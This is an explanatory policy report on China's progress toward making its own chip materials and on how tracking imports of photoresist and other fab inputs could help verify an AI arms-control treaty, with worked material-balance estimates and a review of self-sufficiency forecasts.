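# Chinese Independence in Chip Materials and the Future of Treaty Verification by Tracking Imports

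## Chip materials and the problem of an undeclared chip plant

Semiconductor materials are the substances that a chip plant, or fab, uses up or turns into chips: discs of pure silicon, light-sensitive liquids, gases, acids, polishing slurries and metals. China has long imported the most technically demanding of these, especially from Japan, and its government is funding domestic replacements. This matters for arms control for artificial intelligence because one proposed way to find a secret fab is to track who buys the materials it would need, and foreign sellers can't report what a fab buys from Chinese suppliers.

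### One wafer through a fab

A fab receives its silicon as polished discs called wafers, 300 millimetres across in advanced plants. The wafer maker melts very pure silicon, pulls a single cylindrical crystal from the melt and saws it into slices. The fab builds many copies of a chip on each wafer at once, layer by layer, with transistors at the bottom and metal wiring above them. A finished chip may contain dozens of layers, and Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021) write in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* that making one often takes more than 1,000 steps.

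Most layers go through much the same cycle. A deposition machine lays down a thin film, such as an insulator or a metal. Some machines let gases react on the hot surface (silane supplies silicon, tungsten hexafluoride supplies tungsten), while others knock atoms off a solid block of metal called a sputtering target. Next, a nozzle drops a little photoresist, a liquid that becomes more or less soluble where light strikes it, onto the spinning wafer. Most of the liquid flies off the edge and down the drain.

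The exposure machine then shines light through a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer, and lenses shrink the image onto the resist. This step consumes little material, although the laser needs a gas mixture (argon, fluorine and neon in the machines that matter most here). A developer, usually a dilute alkaline solution, washes away the soluble part of the resist and leaves the film bare in the shape of the pattern. In most layers, the fab then uses a plasma of fluorine or chlorine compounds to etch away the film wherever no resist covers it. In some, it instead fires boron, phosphorus or arsenic atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts.

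Acids, peroxide and solvents strip off the remaining resist, and ultrapure water rinses the wafer. If the surface is uneven, the fab polishes it flat with a pad and a slurry of fine silica or ceria grains, then cleans off the grains before starting the next layer. The order is slightly different for copper wiring, where the fab first etches trenches, then fills them with copper from a plating bath and polishes away the excess.

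Khan and colleagues sort what a fab buys into seven classes. The last column below follows from the steps just described and matters for inferring a fab's output from its purchases.

| Class | Where the fab uses it | What sets the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | Base of every chip | One for each wafer started, plus test wafers |
| Photoresists | Carrying the pattern | Number of coats per wafer |
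| Photomasks | Holding the pattern during exposure | Number of designs and exposures; one mask serves many wafers |
| Electronic gases | Deposition, etching, implanting, lasers | Number and depth of those steps |
| Wet chemicals | Developing, stripping, cleaning | Number of passes and cleans |
| Deposition materials | Films and wiring | Number and thickness of films |
| Slurries and pads | Polishing | Number of polishing steps |

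A fab needs all seven classes of material to make any chips, yet the materials are cheap relative to what they make possible. Using 2019 data, Khan and colleagues attributed 2.5 percent of the value in the semiconductor supply chain to wafers and 4.1 percent to all other fab materials, compared with 14.9 percent for the machines in the fab. The low cost matters for a treaty because a state could afford to stockpile most of these materials, and a supplier has little revenue at stake in any single customer's order.

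Firms based in Japan then held 56 percent of the wafer market and Chinese firms 4 percent. The same paper listed photoresists among China's greatest weaknesses and raw materials among its strengths. China mines and refines a great deal but has had more trouble with the later steps of purification and formulation. These figures predate the export controls of 2022 and 2023 and do not give China's present share of the photoresist market.

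### Seven nanometres without EUV

Chipmakers name each generation of their technology after a length, but the name no longer corresponds to any dimension on the chip, so "7-nanometre" is best read as a generation label, like "4G" for mobile phones. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) dates the first Chinese volume production of this generation to 2023, at Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a contract chipmaker. In September of that year, Huawei launched smartphones with a 7-nanometre chip that a Chinese plant had made on foreign machines.

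SMIC did this without the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that the industry's leaders now use for their finest layers. These machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls keep them out of Chinese fabs. The next best light comes from argon fluoride (ArF) lasers, at 193 nanometres.

Wavelength limits how fine a pattern one exposure can print. If lines and gaps are equally wide, the narrowest printable line is

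width = k × wavelength ÷ NA,

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best ArF machines put water between lens and wafer and reach an NA of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 36 nanometres. Lines can therefore repeat no more often than every 72 nanometres, and somewhat less often in real production. The tightest wiring in a 7-nanometre-class chip repeats roughly every 40. For an EUV machine with an NA of 0.33 the same formula gives a line of about 10 nanometres, so one exposure is enough.

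A fab with only ArF light can print finer lines than a single exposure allows by building up one layer in several passes. In the simplest method, it prints every second line, etches those lines into a hard film, coats the wafer with fresh photoresist and prints the lines in between. Each extra pass requires more photoresist, developer and etching gas, another photomask and another round of cleaning.

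In another method, the fab prints widely spaced ridges and deposits a thin film over them. It etches the film until only the parts on the two sides of each ridge remain, then removes the ridges, leaving two thin walls in place of each one. Doing this twice gives four lines for every one printed. This method needs fewer coats of resist to form the lines, but it uses more deposition material and etching gas, and the fab still needs further exposures to cut the lines where the circuit needs breaks. Neither method is unique to China. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began volume production with its first 7-nanometre process in 2018 using only ArF light.

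An invented example shows how much more photoresist a fab without EUV might use. Suppose a chip has 60 patterned layers, and 12 of them are too fine for one ArF exposure and need three passes each. The wafer then receives 48 + 36 = 84 coats of photoresist, 40 percent more than the 60 a fab with EUV would apply. More passes also mean more spoiled chips, since each pattern must land within a few nanometres of the last. If the share of good chips falls from 80 to 50 percent, the fab has to start 1.6 times as many wafers to get the same number of good chips. Each good chip then requires about 2.2 times as many coats (1.4 × 1.6).

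A hidden Chinese fab would need more material per chip than a comparable plant with EUV, which should make it easier to find. But the actual amount per chip depends on the design and on how well the fab runs, and chipmakers keep both secret. An outsider who does not know the number of lithography passes or the share of chips that work cannot estimate with much confidence how many chips a given quantity of photoresist represents.

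### Why an AI agreement would look for hidden fabs

Developers train the most capable AI systems on large numbers of specialised processors. Grunewald and Phenicie put the number at about 25,000 for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when they wrote, and noted that the number for a typical leading model was rising. They added that developers could in principle use other hardware, such as consumer graphics cards, but that none at the frontier did.

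This makes chips attractive to count under an agreement. Processors are physical objects made in a small number of plants, and they run in data centres that draw a great deal of power, so they are easier to track than software, which can be copied freely, or research ideas, which people can carry in their heads. If an agreement capped the size of training runs or the total computing power each side could use, the parties could keep a register of chips based on sales records and the declared output of known fabs. Inspectors would check the register against the chips they found in data centres.

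Chips from a party's secret fab would never enter such a register, because no sale or factory record would show them. Unless inspectors happened to find the data centre that housed them, the chip count would match the register even though the party was breaking the limit.

The fab would not have to be large. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 whole processors of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest size that exposure machines can print. If half of them work, each wafer yields 30. The 25,000 chips used to train GPT-4 would take fewer than 850 wafers, and a million chips would take about 33,000. A fab starting 3,000 wafers a month could process that many in eleven months. Large commercial fabs start tens of thousands of wafers a month.

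In some respects, that arithmetic makes cheating look easier than it would be. A processor is useless for this work without fast memory; the version of Nvidia's H100 that Grunewald and Phenicie describe has six stacks of it around the central chip. A secret programme would have to divert memory from declared plants or make its own, and would need somewhere to package it with the processors. 7-nanometre-class chips also do less work than the newest ones, so the programme would need more of them.

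A more basic objection is that a state intent on cheating seems to have easier options than building a secret fab. It could hide processors it bought or made before the agreement took effect, or understate the output of a declared fab. A secret fab would need a clean room, exposure machines that only a few companies make, and engineers whose absence from their old jobs somebody might notice.

For a short agreement, the objection seems right. A new fab takes years to build and bring up to good yields, so a pause of a year or two could be over before a hidden plant contributed anything, unless the plant existed beforehand. A hidden fab matters more over a decade, because it can keep producing, while a hidden stock of processors is finite and falls behind as hardware improves. Inspectors at a declared fab also get better at reading its accounts over time, and the better the other checks work,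 the more a cheating party gains from a hidden fab. The case for looking for undeclared fabs is therefore strongest for a long-lived treaty, which is also the kind most exposed to changes in what China can make for itself.

The United States and China are still far from agreeing to this kind of verification. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the dialogue's next round. When the presidents met in Shenzhen that November, they reached an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but it appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. They also promised "joint guardrails", which WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes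 as having neither details nor a timetable.

The November round of the dialogue had produced no widely reported result by the start of December, and no treaty that would track chip materials is known to be under negotiation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

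### Independence and its cost to verification

The designers of such a treaty would want to know when China could make every material needed for advanced logic, meaning processor chips of the 7-nanometre class or finer. The answer depends on chemistry, purity and the lengthy tests that fab engineers run on a new supplier's product before using it in production. Full independence means that no foreign material enters at any level of the supply chain, so a Chinese photoresist mixed from a Japanese resin does not qualify.

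If China became fully independent in chip materials, the effect on verification would depend largely on the treaty. A treaty that relied on foreign suppliers' sales records would lose its main source of evidence. If it also required China to declare its own chemical plants and let inspectors into them, those inspections could still provide evidence.

The loss could also come earlier or later than national statistics suggest. Suppose Chinese firms supply 95 percent of the materials that the country's fabs use, but the missing 5 percent includes an ingredient that only foreign companies can make well enough. Every advanced fab in China, including any hidden ones, would still depend on that ingredient, so records of its sale would remain informative. Now suppose Chinese firms can make every material to the required standard, but only enough to meet 5 percent of the country's demand. China's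 self-sufficiency rate, the share of demand that domestic suppliers meet, would be very low, but a small secret fab could still get all its supplies from those firms, and foreign sellers would have no record of them.

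## How tracking material purchases could expose an undeclared plant

### Materials in existing proposals

Nuclear arms control already includes procurement monitoring, which means watching for the purchases a secret weapons programme would have to make. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, applied the method to chips. He imagined an agreement under which states report their cutting-edge AI chips, and the machines that make them, to an international body. A state could then produce chips in secret in three ways: under-reporting the output of a declared fab, installing undeclared machines there, or building an undeclared fab.

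Baker suggested looking for undeclared fabs by using satellites and other intelligence to spot construction, and by monitoring fab suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases of materials or machines. A party could demand a challenge inspection of any site it suspected, which would settle doubts about that site. He would also check declared fabs' purchases for signs of under-reporting. A fab that orders more material than its reported output requires may be wasting it, storing it, passing it on, or making more chips than it reports.

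Baker wanted to show that verification could rest on methods with nuclear precedents, and wrote that his scheme was not a policy suggestion. He tentatively judged the scheme as a whole highly reliable, but his list of the layers that could catch at least 90 percent of violations includes procurement monitoring only as part of the search for undeclared machines in declared fabs. The appendix doesn't specify any materials or quantities. It also doesn't distinguish suppliers abroad from suppliers inside the inspected country, a distinction that matters a great deal if China makes its own materials.

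Later proposals have added little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers the subject in one row of a long table, which proposes that intelligence agencies and an international body track the major parts of the supply chain, from raw materials to EUV machines and clean-room components. Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of this as medium, meaning that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining technical problems in a year, given political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks. They thought it would take one to three years to set up. They had low confidence in most of their ratings, doubted whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking, and left the details to future work. In another row, they suggested using financial intelligence to look for purchases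 of relevant raw materials, which they considered feasible within a year.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls supply-chain verification important for many of the agreements it examines. It mentions tracking "specialized equipment and materials" as a way to identify all the relevant fabs, but its only example is the EUV machine, and for reasons of space it refers the reader to other publications. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) names a material, silicon wafers, but as something to withhold from certain actors, not to count. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have a technical body monitor "key inputs" to chip production and leaves the monitoring methods to an annex.

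Tracking chemicals has been neglected because the critical machines and chip plants look easier to watch. Only a few companies make the machines, and fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips. Scher and Thiergart thought that tracking EUV machines and other critical components would probably make it feasible to prevent covert chip production for years. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), nobody can build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today because such a plant is too large and complex. The paper predicts that covert fabs will become feasible as agreements have to control smaller amounts of computing power, and it recommends tracking manufacturing equipment alongside chips.

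These arguments only partly apply to China, because SMIC already makes 7-nanometre-class chips without EUV machines, and a hidden fab using the same methods would not appear in any register of EUV sales. Tracking materials also has an advantage over tracking machines, because a fab can buy its machines once, perhaps before the treaty exists, but has to keep obtaining materials for as long as it runs.

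### From a delivery to an inspection

Harack and colleagues point out that a claim that "no X is occurring" is hard to verify, because inspectors may have to check every way X could occur. Suppliers' customer lists can shorten that search. China has many industrial buildings, but only a few foreign firms sell the most demanding chip materials, and they know where they send their goods.

Suppose a treaty listed photoresists for ArF machines. Sellers would report every delivery to the treaty body, giving the product, batch number, quantity, buyer and address. The leading sellers are Japanese, so an agreement between the United States and China would work only if Japan's government required them to report. Staff at the treaty body would match the deliveries to a register of declared fabs. They would ask for an explanation if a delivery went to an address outside the register, or if a declared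 fab ordered more than its reported production would need. Another party to the treaty could demand a challenge inspection if the answer didn't satisfy it.

Inspectors can treat a single delivery of photoresist to an unregistered address as suspicious without knowing how much photoresist a chip requires. To judge whether a declared fab has bought too much, however, they have to know how many coats it applies to each wafer and how much liquid goes into each coat.

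Sales records would also be easier to act on than secret intelligence. A government that learns of a hidden fab from a spy may keep quiet for fear of exposing its source, a problem Harack and colleagues call the disclosure dilemma. It could cite a report that a seller filed under the treaty without that risk.

A careful cheat could avoid ordering in the hidden fab's name by buying through a trading company, or by having a declared fab order a little extra and pass it on. The treaty could counter the first method by requiring resellers to report as well. The second is illustrated by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which describes in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* two Chinese fab buildings joined by a bridge that carries wafers between them. One works on advanced AI chips and is on a US trade blacklist. The other runs only older processes and can import equipment freely. SemiAnalysis suspects that the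 two share what they buy. Its example concerns machines, but a bottle of photoresist would be much easier to move.

In a case like this, the seller's report would be accurate and the address legitimate. Inspectors could discover the diversion only by checking what the declared fab did with its purchases.

### Ten tonnes of photoresist

An invented fab gives a sense of the quantities. Suppose it starts 10,000 wafers a month and applies 40 coats of ArF photoresist to each, at 2 millilitres a coat. Over a year it uses

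10,000 × 12 × 40 × 2 ml = 9.6 million ml,

or 9,600 litres. A litre of photoresist weighs roughly a kilogram, so the fab needs about 10 tonnes a year.

These inputs are assumptions, since fabs do not publish their recipes. Forty coats fits the hypothetical chip in the previous section, whose 12 finest layers needed 36 ArF coats in total. A few other layers would need one ArF coat each, and the rest would use resists for longer wavelengths. The volume per coat is less certain because it depends on the coating machine and on whether the fab first wets the wafer with solvent to help the resist spread. At 1 millilitre a coat, the fab would need about 5 tonnes a year, and at 4 millilitres, about 19 tonnes. Test wafers, spoiled coats and liquid left in pipes and bottles would add to these amounts.

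With 30 working processors per wafer, as in the earlier estimate, this fab could make 3.6 million processors a year. That would be an enormous secret programme. Smaller ones need proportionately less photoresist:

| Wafers started per month | Working processors per year | ArF photoresist per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 360,000 | About 1 tonne |
| 3,000 | 1.1 million | About 3 tonnes |
| 10,000 | 3.6 million | About 10 tonnes |

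The 25,000 processors that OpenAI used to train GPT-4 would have taken about 67 litres on these assumptions.

Published trade statistics are far too coarse to reveal such amounts. *大陸不是南韓*, a July 2026 commentary on the Taiwanese news site yam News (蕃新聞), reports that China imported 21,100 tonnes of semiconductor photoresist from Japan from January to May that year, under customs code 3707909010. The larger hidden fab would use 4 tonnes in five months, or about one part in 5,000 of that trade. At that pace, a 1 percent change in annual imports would be roughly 500 tonnes, enough to supply about fifty such fabs for a year.

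The customs figure, which the commentary takes from the Chinese customs website, needs some caution because it is hard to reconcile with the commentary's figure for worldwide photoresist sales, only a little over 2 billion dollars. At the reported pace, China would import more than 50,000 tonnes a year from Japan. Even if that were all the photoresist sold in the world, its average price would be below 60 dollars a kilogram, which is implausibly cheap for advanced grades. Either one of the figures is wrong, or the customs code covers a lot of cheaper material, perhaps including resists for display panels and circuit boards. But even if the true tonnage were a tenth of the reported one, the hidden fab would still account for only one part in 500.

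The same commentary reports that imports under this code rose slightly from a year earlier while new Chinese orders for ArF photoresist fell almost to zero. The claim about ArF orders seems to rest on a self-published financial blog and may be wrong. If it is right, the national total rose even though buyers nearly stopped ordering the product a hidden fab would need.

Suppliers' records would be much more informative because a company keeps separate accounts for each product and customer. If all of China used 1,000 tonnes of ArF photoresist a year, the hidden fab's 10 tonnes would be 1 percent of the total, and the seller would find it hard to overlook an unfamiliar customer ordering that much.

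### Adding domestic output

Sales records follow individual deliveries. Inspectors could also add up the whole country's supply of a material and compare it with the uses that the country reports. This calculation is called a material balance:

imports + domestic output − exports − declared use − growth in stocks = unexplained remainder

For an invented year, let imports of ArF photoresist be 950 tonnes, domestic output 50, exports zero, declared use 980 and growth in stocks 10. The remainder is

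950 + 50 − 0 − 980 − 10 = 10 tonnes,

which is what the hidden fab consumed. If all the figures were exact, any remainder above zero would be evidence of undeclared use. Real figures contain errors, so inspectors have to decide how large a remainder deserves suspicion.

One convention is to set the alarm at two standard deviations, where a standard deviation is roughly the typical size of the error. Random errors alone would then set off the alarm in about 2 percent of years. Suppose inspectors know every quantity in the balance exactly except domestic output, which they estimate with a standard deviation of 10 percent. If domestic output is 50 tonnes, the standard deviation is 5 tonnes and the alarm threshold is 10 tonnes. Once Chinese firms supply more than 5 percent of the 1,000 tonnes, the threshold rises above 10 tonnes, and a diversion of that size is too small to set off the alarm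 by itself.

| Domestic share of supply | Domestic output | Standard deviation | Remainder needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 tonnes | 1 tonne | 2 tonnes |
| 5% | 50 tonnes | 5 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| 20% | 200 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 40 tonnes |
| 50% | 500 tonnes | 50 tonnes | 100 tonnes |

At a domestic share of 50 percent, hidden fabs that together start about 100,000 wafers a month could go unnoticed. The table also somewhat overstates how well inspectors could detect diversions. A diversion exactly as large as the alarm level would trigger the alarm only half the time, because random errors are as likely to shrink the remainder as to enlarge it.

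More generally, the domestic share at which a diversion disappears is

share = D ÷ (2 × e × T),

where D is the diverted amount, T the country's total supply and e the relative error in domestic output. The result depends heavily on T, and the 1,000 tonnes used here is a round number, not an estimate of Chinese demand. If total supply were 200 tonnes, a 10-tonne diversion would remain visible until the domestic share reached 25 percent. A smaller fab using 3 tonnes a year would disappear at 1.5 percent of a 1,000-tonne supply.

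This assumes that inspectors have a fairly good estimate of domestic output, which foreign suppliers' records alone don't provide. Inspectors using only those records could no longer detect the hidden fab once Chinese firms could make 10 tonnes of good enough photoresist, or 1 percent of the supply in this example. If they could estimate domestic output to within 10 percent, they might still notice the diversion when Chinese firms made between 1 and 5 percent of the supply. Better estimates would extend that range, and declarations by Chinese chemical plants are the obvious way to get them.

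Quality problems with Chinese materials may delay the loss of import tracking as a way to detect a hidden fab. A domestic photoresist that works well enough for older chips could leave too many defects in 7-nanometre-class wiring, in which case the first 10 tonnes of Chinese output would be of little use to such a fab. But its managers might accept a lower yield than a commercial fab would if the alternative was to place an order that foreign governments could see.

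The amount that declared fabs use is also uncertain. They could conceal the entire 10 tonnes by overstating their use by about 1 percent, for example by reporting 2.02 millilitres a coat instead of 2.00. Inspectors would have to check the coating machines' settings, the empty bottles and the waste, because most of the liquid runs off the spinning wafer and what remains would not show how much was used. Even honest fabs would make errors. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so if the standard deviation is 3 tonnes for declared use and 4 tonnes for domestic output, it is 5 tonnes for the whole balance. The alarm threshold would then reach 10 tonnes at a domestic share of only 4 percent.

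Several years of data would help if the errors were independent from year to year. Over four years, the missing photoresist would add up to 40 tonnes while the standard deviation would only double, so inspectors could detect the diversion up to a domestic share of 10 percent instead of 5. But an error that recurs every year doesn't average out. A state that wanted to supply a hidden fab would understate its domestic production every year, and more years of data wouldn't help inspectors who took its figures at face value.

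Import tracking can fail long before China makes all its own chip materials, unless an indispensable ingredient still comes only from abroad. China would produce none of that ingredient, so there would be no error from estimating domestic output. Suppose Chinese firms mix all of the country's ArF photoresist but import the resin, its main solid ingredient. A hidden fab could buy photoresist at home, but its supplier would still need imported resin, which would appear in foreign sales records.

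Inspectors tracking the resin would have to look for a much smaller quantity. If resin made up 5 percent of the photoresist by weight, the hidden fab's 10 tonnes would contain only half a tonne of it. The records would show a delivery to a chemical company that supplies many fabs, so inspectors would also have to account for the photoresist the company made and sold. Tracking a foreign ingredient deep in the supply chain keeps some evidence outside China, but inspectors can learn less from it about where the finished material went.

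### Stocks bought before a treaty

A state that expected a treaty could buy materials in advance. If its declared fabs ordered 3 percent more ArF photoresist than they needed for one year, out of a supply of 1,000 tonnes, they would accumulate 30 tonnes. The length of time for which a stock hides a fab is

delay = stock ÷ annual use,

so 30 tonnes would supply the fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month for three years, and the one that starts 3,000 for about ten. During that time neither fab would need to buy any photoresist.

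The material balance would not reveal the stock either. Import figures collected under the treaty would not include goods that arrived before it took effect. If the state also left those goods out of its opening inventory, using them would not reduce its declared stocks. In the invented example, the remainder would stay at zero for three years while the fab ran at full capacity, then jump to 10 tonnes in the fourth.

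How much a stockpile of materials weakens this method depends on how long the agreement lasts. A three-year stockpile would outlast a two-year pause, so tracking purchases would do almost nothing to verify the pause. Under a treaty meant to last a decade, the larger fab would have to start buying materials in the fourth year. Inspectors would then discover it, but only after it had made up to 10.8 million processors at the assumed yield.

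The treaty could require sellers to hand over records from the years before it took effect. Inspectors would look for purchases that exceeded what the declared fabs could have used at the time, and ask to see the surplus. A surplus would be weak evidence by itself, because Chinese fabs that fear export controls have an innocent reason to stockpile. But the purchases would give inspectors an upper limit on how much material could be missing. A long record would also make it harder for a state to hide extra purchases by spreading them over many years.

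A state that controls its declared fabs could keep a hidden stock of perishable materials, such as photoresist, usable for years by rotating it. The declared fabs would take the oldest bottles from the stock and replace them with fresh ones from their regular deliveries. In the example, the declared fabs use 980 tonnes a year, so they could go through all 30 tonnes of the hidden stock in less than two weeks. The stock would still shrink as the hidden fab used it, but no bottle would have to last three years.

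Rotation would leave traces, however. The declared fabs would be using older batches than their delivery records implied, and an inspector might notice by comparing the batch numbers on bottles with the sellers' reports. Rotation would also involve staff at fabs that inspectors visit, any of whom could reveal it. A limited shelf life therefore still helps a treaty, because it forces a cheat to keep moving material through places under observation.

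### Five tests for an input worth tracking

Whether tracking works depends on the material, and the examples above suggest five tests for choosing one. The first is that the material must be indispensable, meaning no fab can make advanced chips without it or replace it with something the treaty doesn't list. Fabs can adjust their recipes somewhat. For instance, forming fine lines from deposited film instead of by repeated exposure uses less photoresist. Changes like this make the quantity a fab buys harder to interpret, but the fab still has to buy some.

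The input must also be foreign-only, meaning that Chinese firms can't make enough of it to supply even one hidden fab. An input fails this test once they can make a few tonnes of adequate quality, even if declared fabs still import nearly all of theirs. Silicon wafers are easy to count, but they are a doubtful candidate because Chinese firms already had a small share of the world market in 2019. That share doesn't show how many of their wafers were good enough for advanced logic, but if even a small fraction were, a hidden fab could have bought them domestically.

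The input should be specific to advanced chips, which was Scher and Thiergart's concern. It can't be perfectly specific to AI, because a fab uses much the same materials for phone processors as for AI accelerators. ArF photoresist is used beyond advanced logic too. According to yam News, it is also a core material for Chinese production of 28-nanometre chips. A treaty can tolerate some of this overlap because an undeclared fab's purchases are suspicious whatever it makes, but each legitimate use adds to the total purchases that can hide a diversion. Listing a narrower group of products, such as the photoresists that fabs use only for their finest layers, would reduce that total.

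A good input to track is also hard to stockpile, because it spoils, takes up a lot of space or needs special storage. This often conflicts with the need for an input that few other industries buy. An unusual order for a specialised ingredient is easy to notice because it has few other buyers, but a fab may use so little that a few drums would last for years. A bulk chemical is harder to hoard, but so many industries buy it that a hidden fab's orders would not stand out.

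Finally, only a few sellers should supply the input, and all of them should keep records by product and customer. The commentary on yam News describes four Japanese companies as the giants of photoresist, which is few enough to monitor. But even a small seller outside the system could supply a fab that needs only 10 tonnes a year, so the treaty would have to include every country with a capable producer. Those governments would also need the legal power to make companies disclose their customers, and a reason to use it for an agreement they may not have negotiated.

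## What published forecasts of Chinese self-sufficiency say

Chinese executives, foreign banks and market research firms have published many dates and percentages for Chinese self-sufficiency in semiconductors. Most concern finished chips or the machines that make them, and none of the prominent ones is a date by which China will make every material for advanced logic. The percentages are hard to compare because each forecaster counts something different.

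### What counts as self-sufficient

In 2020, Chinese buyers spent $143.4 billion on integrated circuits, the category that covers most chips. Plants in China made $22.7 billion worth, or 15.9 percent. Foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and TSMC owned many of those plants, and companies headquartered in China made only $8.3 billion worth, about 6 percent of the market. These figures come from a study by the market research firm IC Insights, reported by The Elec, a Korean trade publication. For a treaty, the 6 percent figure is probably the better guide, because a plant whose managers report to a head office in Seoul or Taipei would be an awkward place to make chips for a secret Chinese programme.

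A third method measures sales by Chinese chip companies, regardless of who owns the plants that make the chips. The widely quoted rate of 33 percent for 2024 is based on this method. The Taiwanese journalist 盧, in *中國拚2030年晶片自給率8成 美市調公司打臉*, attributes it to the American firm International Business Strategies (IBS), which calculated it from the value of Chinese companies' sales in the Chinese market. Such a rate can include chips designed by a Chinese company but made at a plant in Taiwan.

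A rough calculation for 2020 shows how much this can matter. *Crisis breeds opportunities*, a June 2025 report by Ling, Tan and Au for the Singaporean bank DBS, puts Chinese companies' share of world semiconductor sales in 2020 at 6.4 percent. TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* puts China's share of the world chip market that year at 34 percent. If the Chinese companies had sold everything in China, they would have supplied about 19 percent of the Chinese market, three times the share that IC Insights found for Chinese-owned manufacturers.

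Rates also depend on whether the forecaster measures the number of chips or their value. If a country uses 90 simple chips at $1 each and 10 processors at $100 each, and makes only the simple ones itself, it is 90 percent self-sufficient by number but 8 percent by value. According to CKGSB's *Made in China 2025*, Zhaopeng Xing, a strategist at the bank ANZ, says China has replaced about 80 percent of chip imports. The paper adds that this success is mostly in chips of 28 nanometres and older. Xing's figure is hard to reconcile with IBS's 33 percent unless cheap chips make up most of his count.

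Some forecasters call a fab self-sufficient while it still runs on foreign machines. IDC (2024), another market research firm, wrote that Chinese fabs were already self-sufficient in 22- and 28-nanometre and older processes "given the available equipment tools". The DBS report's summary predicts that China's self-sufficiency rate will rise from around 20 percent to between 50 and 60 percent by 2030, but the body of the report gives the same range as the share of locally made machines in Chinese fabs, mainly those making chips older than 28 nanometres.

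None of these rates measures self-sufficiency in materials. A Chinese-owned fab in Shanghai that coats every wafer with Japanese photoresist raises the national rate for chips as much as one that buys only Chinese materials.

### The record of Made in China 2025

The State Council's *Made in China 2025* (2015), an industrial policy for the following decade, set a goal of 40 percent self-sufficiency in "core components and materials" by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025, as quoted in ISDP's *Made in China 2025*. News reports usually give the 70 percent figure as a goal for chips. Li Yizhong, a former industry minister, later said that China made about a third of the key components it needed and would reach 40 percent by 2020 and 75 percent by 2025, the South China Morning Post reported.

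The *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2015) set separate targets for chips. It was written by the State Strategic Advisory Committee for Building China into a Manufacturing Superpower, led by a vice premier. The committee expected local output to meet 41 percent of Chinese demand in 2015, 49 percent in 2020 and 75 percent in 2030. IC Insights put the rate at 10.2 percent in 2010 and 15.9 percent in 2020, so the committee's 2015 figure was about three times what that firm's method would have given. The committee may have added up the revenues of the companies that design, manufacture and package chips, which would count part of the value of the same chip more than once.

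China fell well short of 70 percent by both of the more recent counts. TechInsights expected plants in China, including foreign-owned ones, to make $33.6 billion worth of chips in 2025, equal to 18 percent of the country's $183.0 billion market. IBS put the rate at 33 percent for 2024, which is also less than half the goal. Neither firm used the committee's method, so their figures don't measure China's progress toward the roadmap's own target for 2030.

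In 2021, IC Insights predicted that plants in China would meet 19.4 percent of the country's chip demand in 2025, about one percentage point more than TechInsights later estimated. Design & Reuse's *China Forecast to Fall Far Short of its "Made in China 2025" Goals for ICs* reports that IC Insights also expected foreign companies to make over half of that output. If that forecast was also right, Chinese-owned plants supplied less than about 9 percent of the market in 2025.

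China's self-sufficiency rate barely moved between 2020 and 2025, even though chip output in the country rose by almost half, because demand grew as well. While China was missing its percentage goals, SMIC went from making no 7-nanometre-class chips to producing them in volume, well beyond the 16- and 14-nanometre processes that the roadmap had scheduled for 2020. The national average was therefore a poor predictor of when China could make advanced logic chips.

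The roadmap's goals for materials were less ambitious than its reputation suggests. It set a goal for Chinese products to make up 50 percent of process materials, first for fabs working at 65 to 32 nanometres and then for a finer generation. It also listed 193-nanometre and EUV photoresists among the technologies to develop, and "Chinese production of raw materials" as a later step, without a percentage target.

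Forecasts for chipmaking machines have been no more accurate than those for chips. In February 2025, TrendForce's *China's Semiconductor Equipment Industry Booming, Self-Sufficiency to Reach 50% by 2025?* reported a prediction that Chinese equipment makers would meet half of domestic demand by the end of the year. In June, Ling and colleagues estimated that domestic machines had met only 10 to 20 percent of that demand over the previous few years.

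### Dates from inside China

In March 2026, 13 Chinese chip executives proposed a new plan for the industry. They included the chairmen of NAURA, the country's largest equipment maker, and of the memory company YMTC. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026), which draws on Nikkei reporting, they want China to be 80 percent self-sufficient in chips by 2030. They also want it to build and test a 7-nanometre production line that uses only domestic equipment, and to produce chips stably at 14 nanometres. Because SMIC already makes finer chips on foreign machines, the 14-nanometre goal presumably refers to domestic machines too. New fabs would have to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers, as Chinascope's *China Targets Raising Semiconductor Self-Sufficiency to 80 Percent* also reports. This requirement would be unnecessary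 if the 50 percent forecast for 2025 had come true.

The plan starts from a reported 33 percent in 2024, so Chinese companies would have to gain 47 percentage points in six years. TechInsights expects the market to grow by 8 percent a year, which would take it from $183 billion in 2025 to about $269 billion in 2030. If Chinese companies still had 33 percent in 2025, their domestic sales would have to rise from about $60 billion to $215 billion, or 29 percent a year for five years. The chairman of the equipment maker AMEC has a slower timetable for his own company. He wants to raise the share of high-performance products that it can supply itself to over 60 percent within five to ten years.

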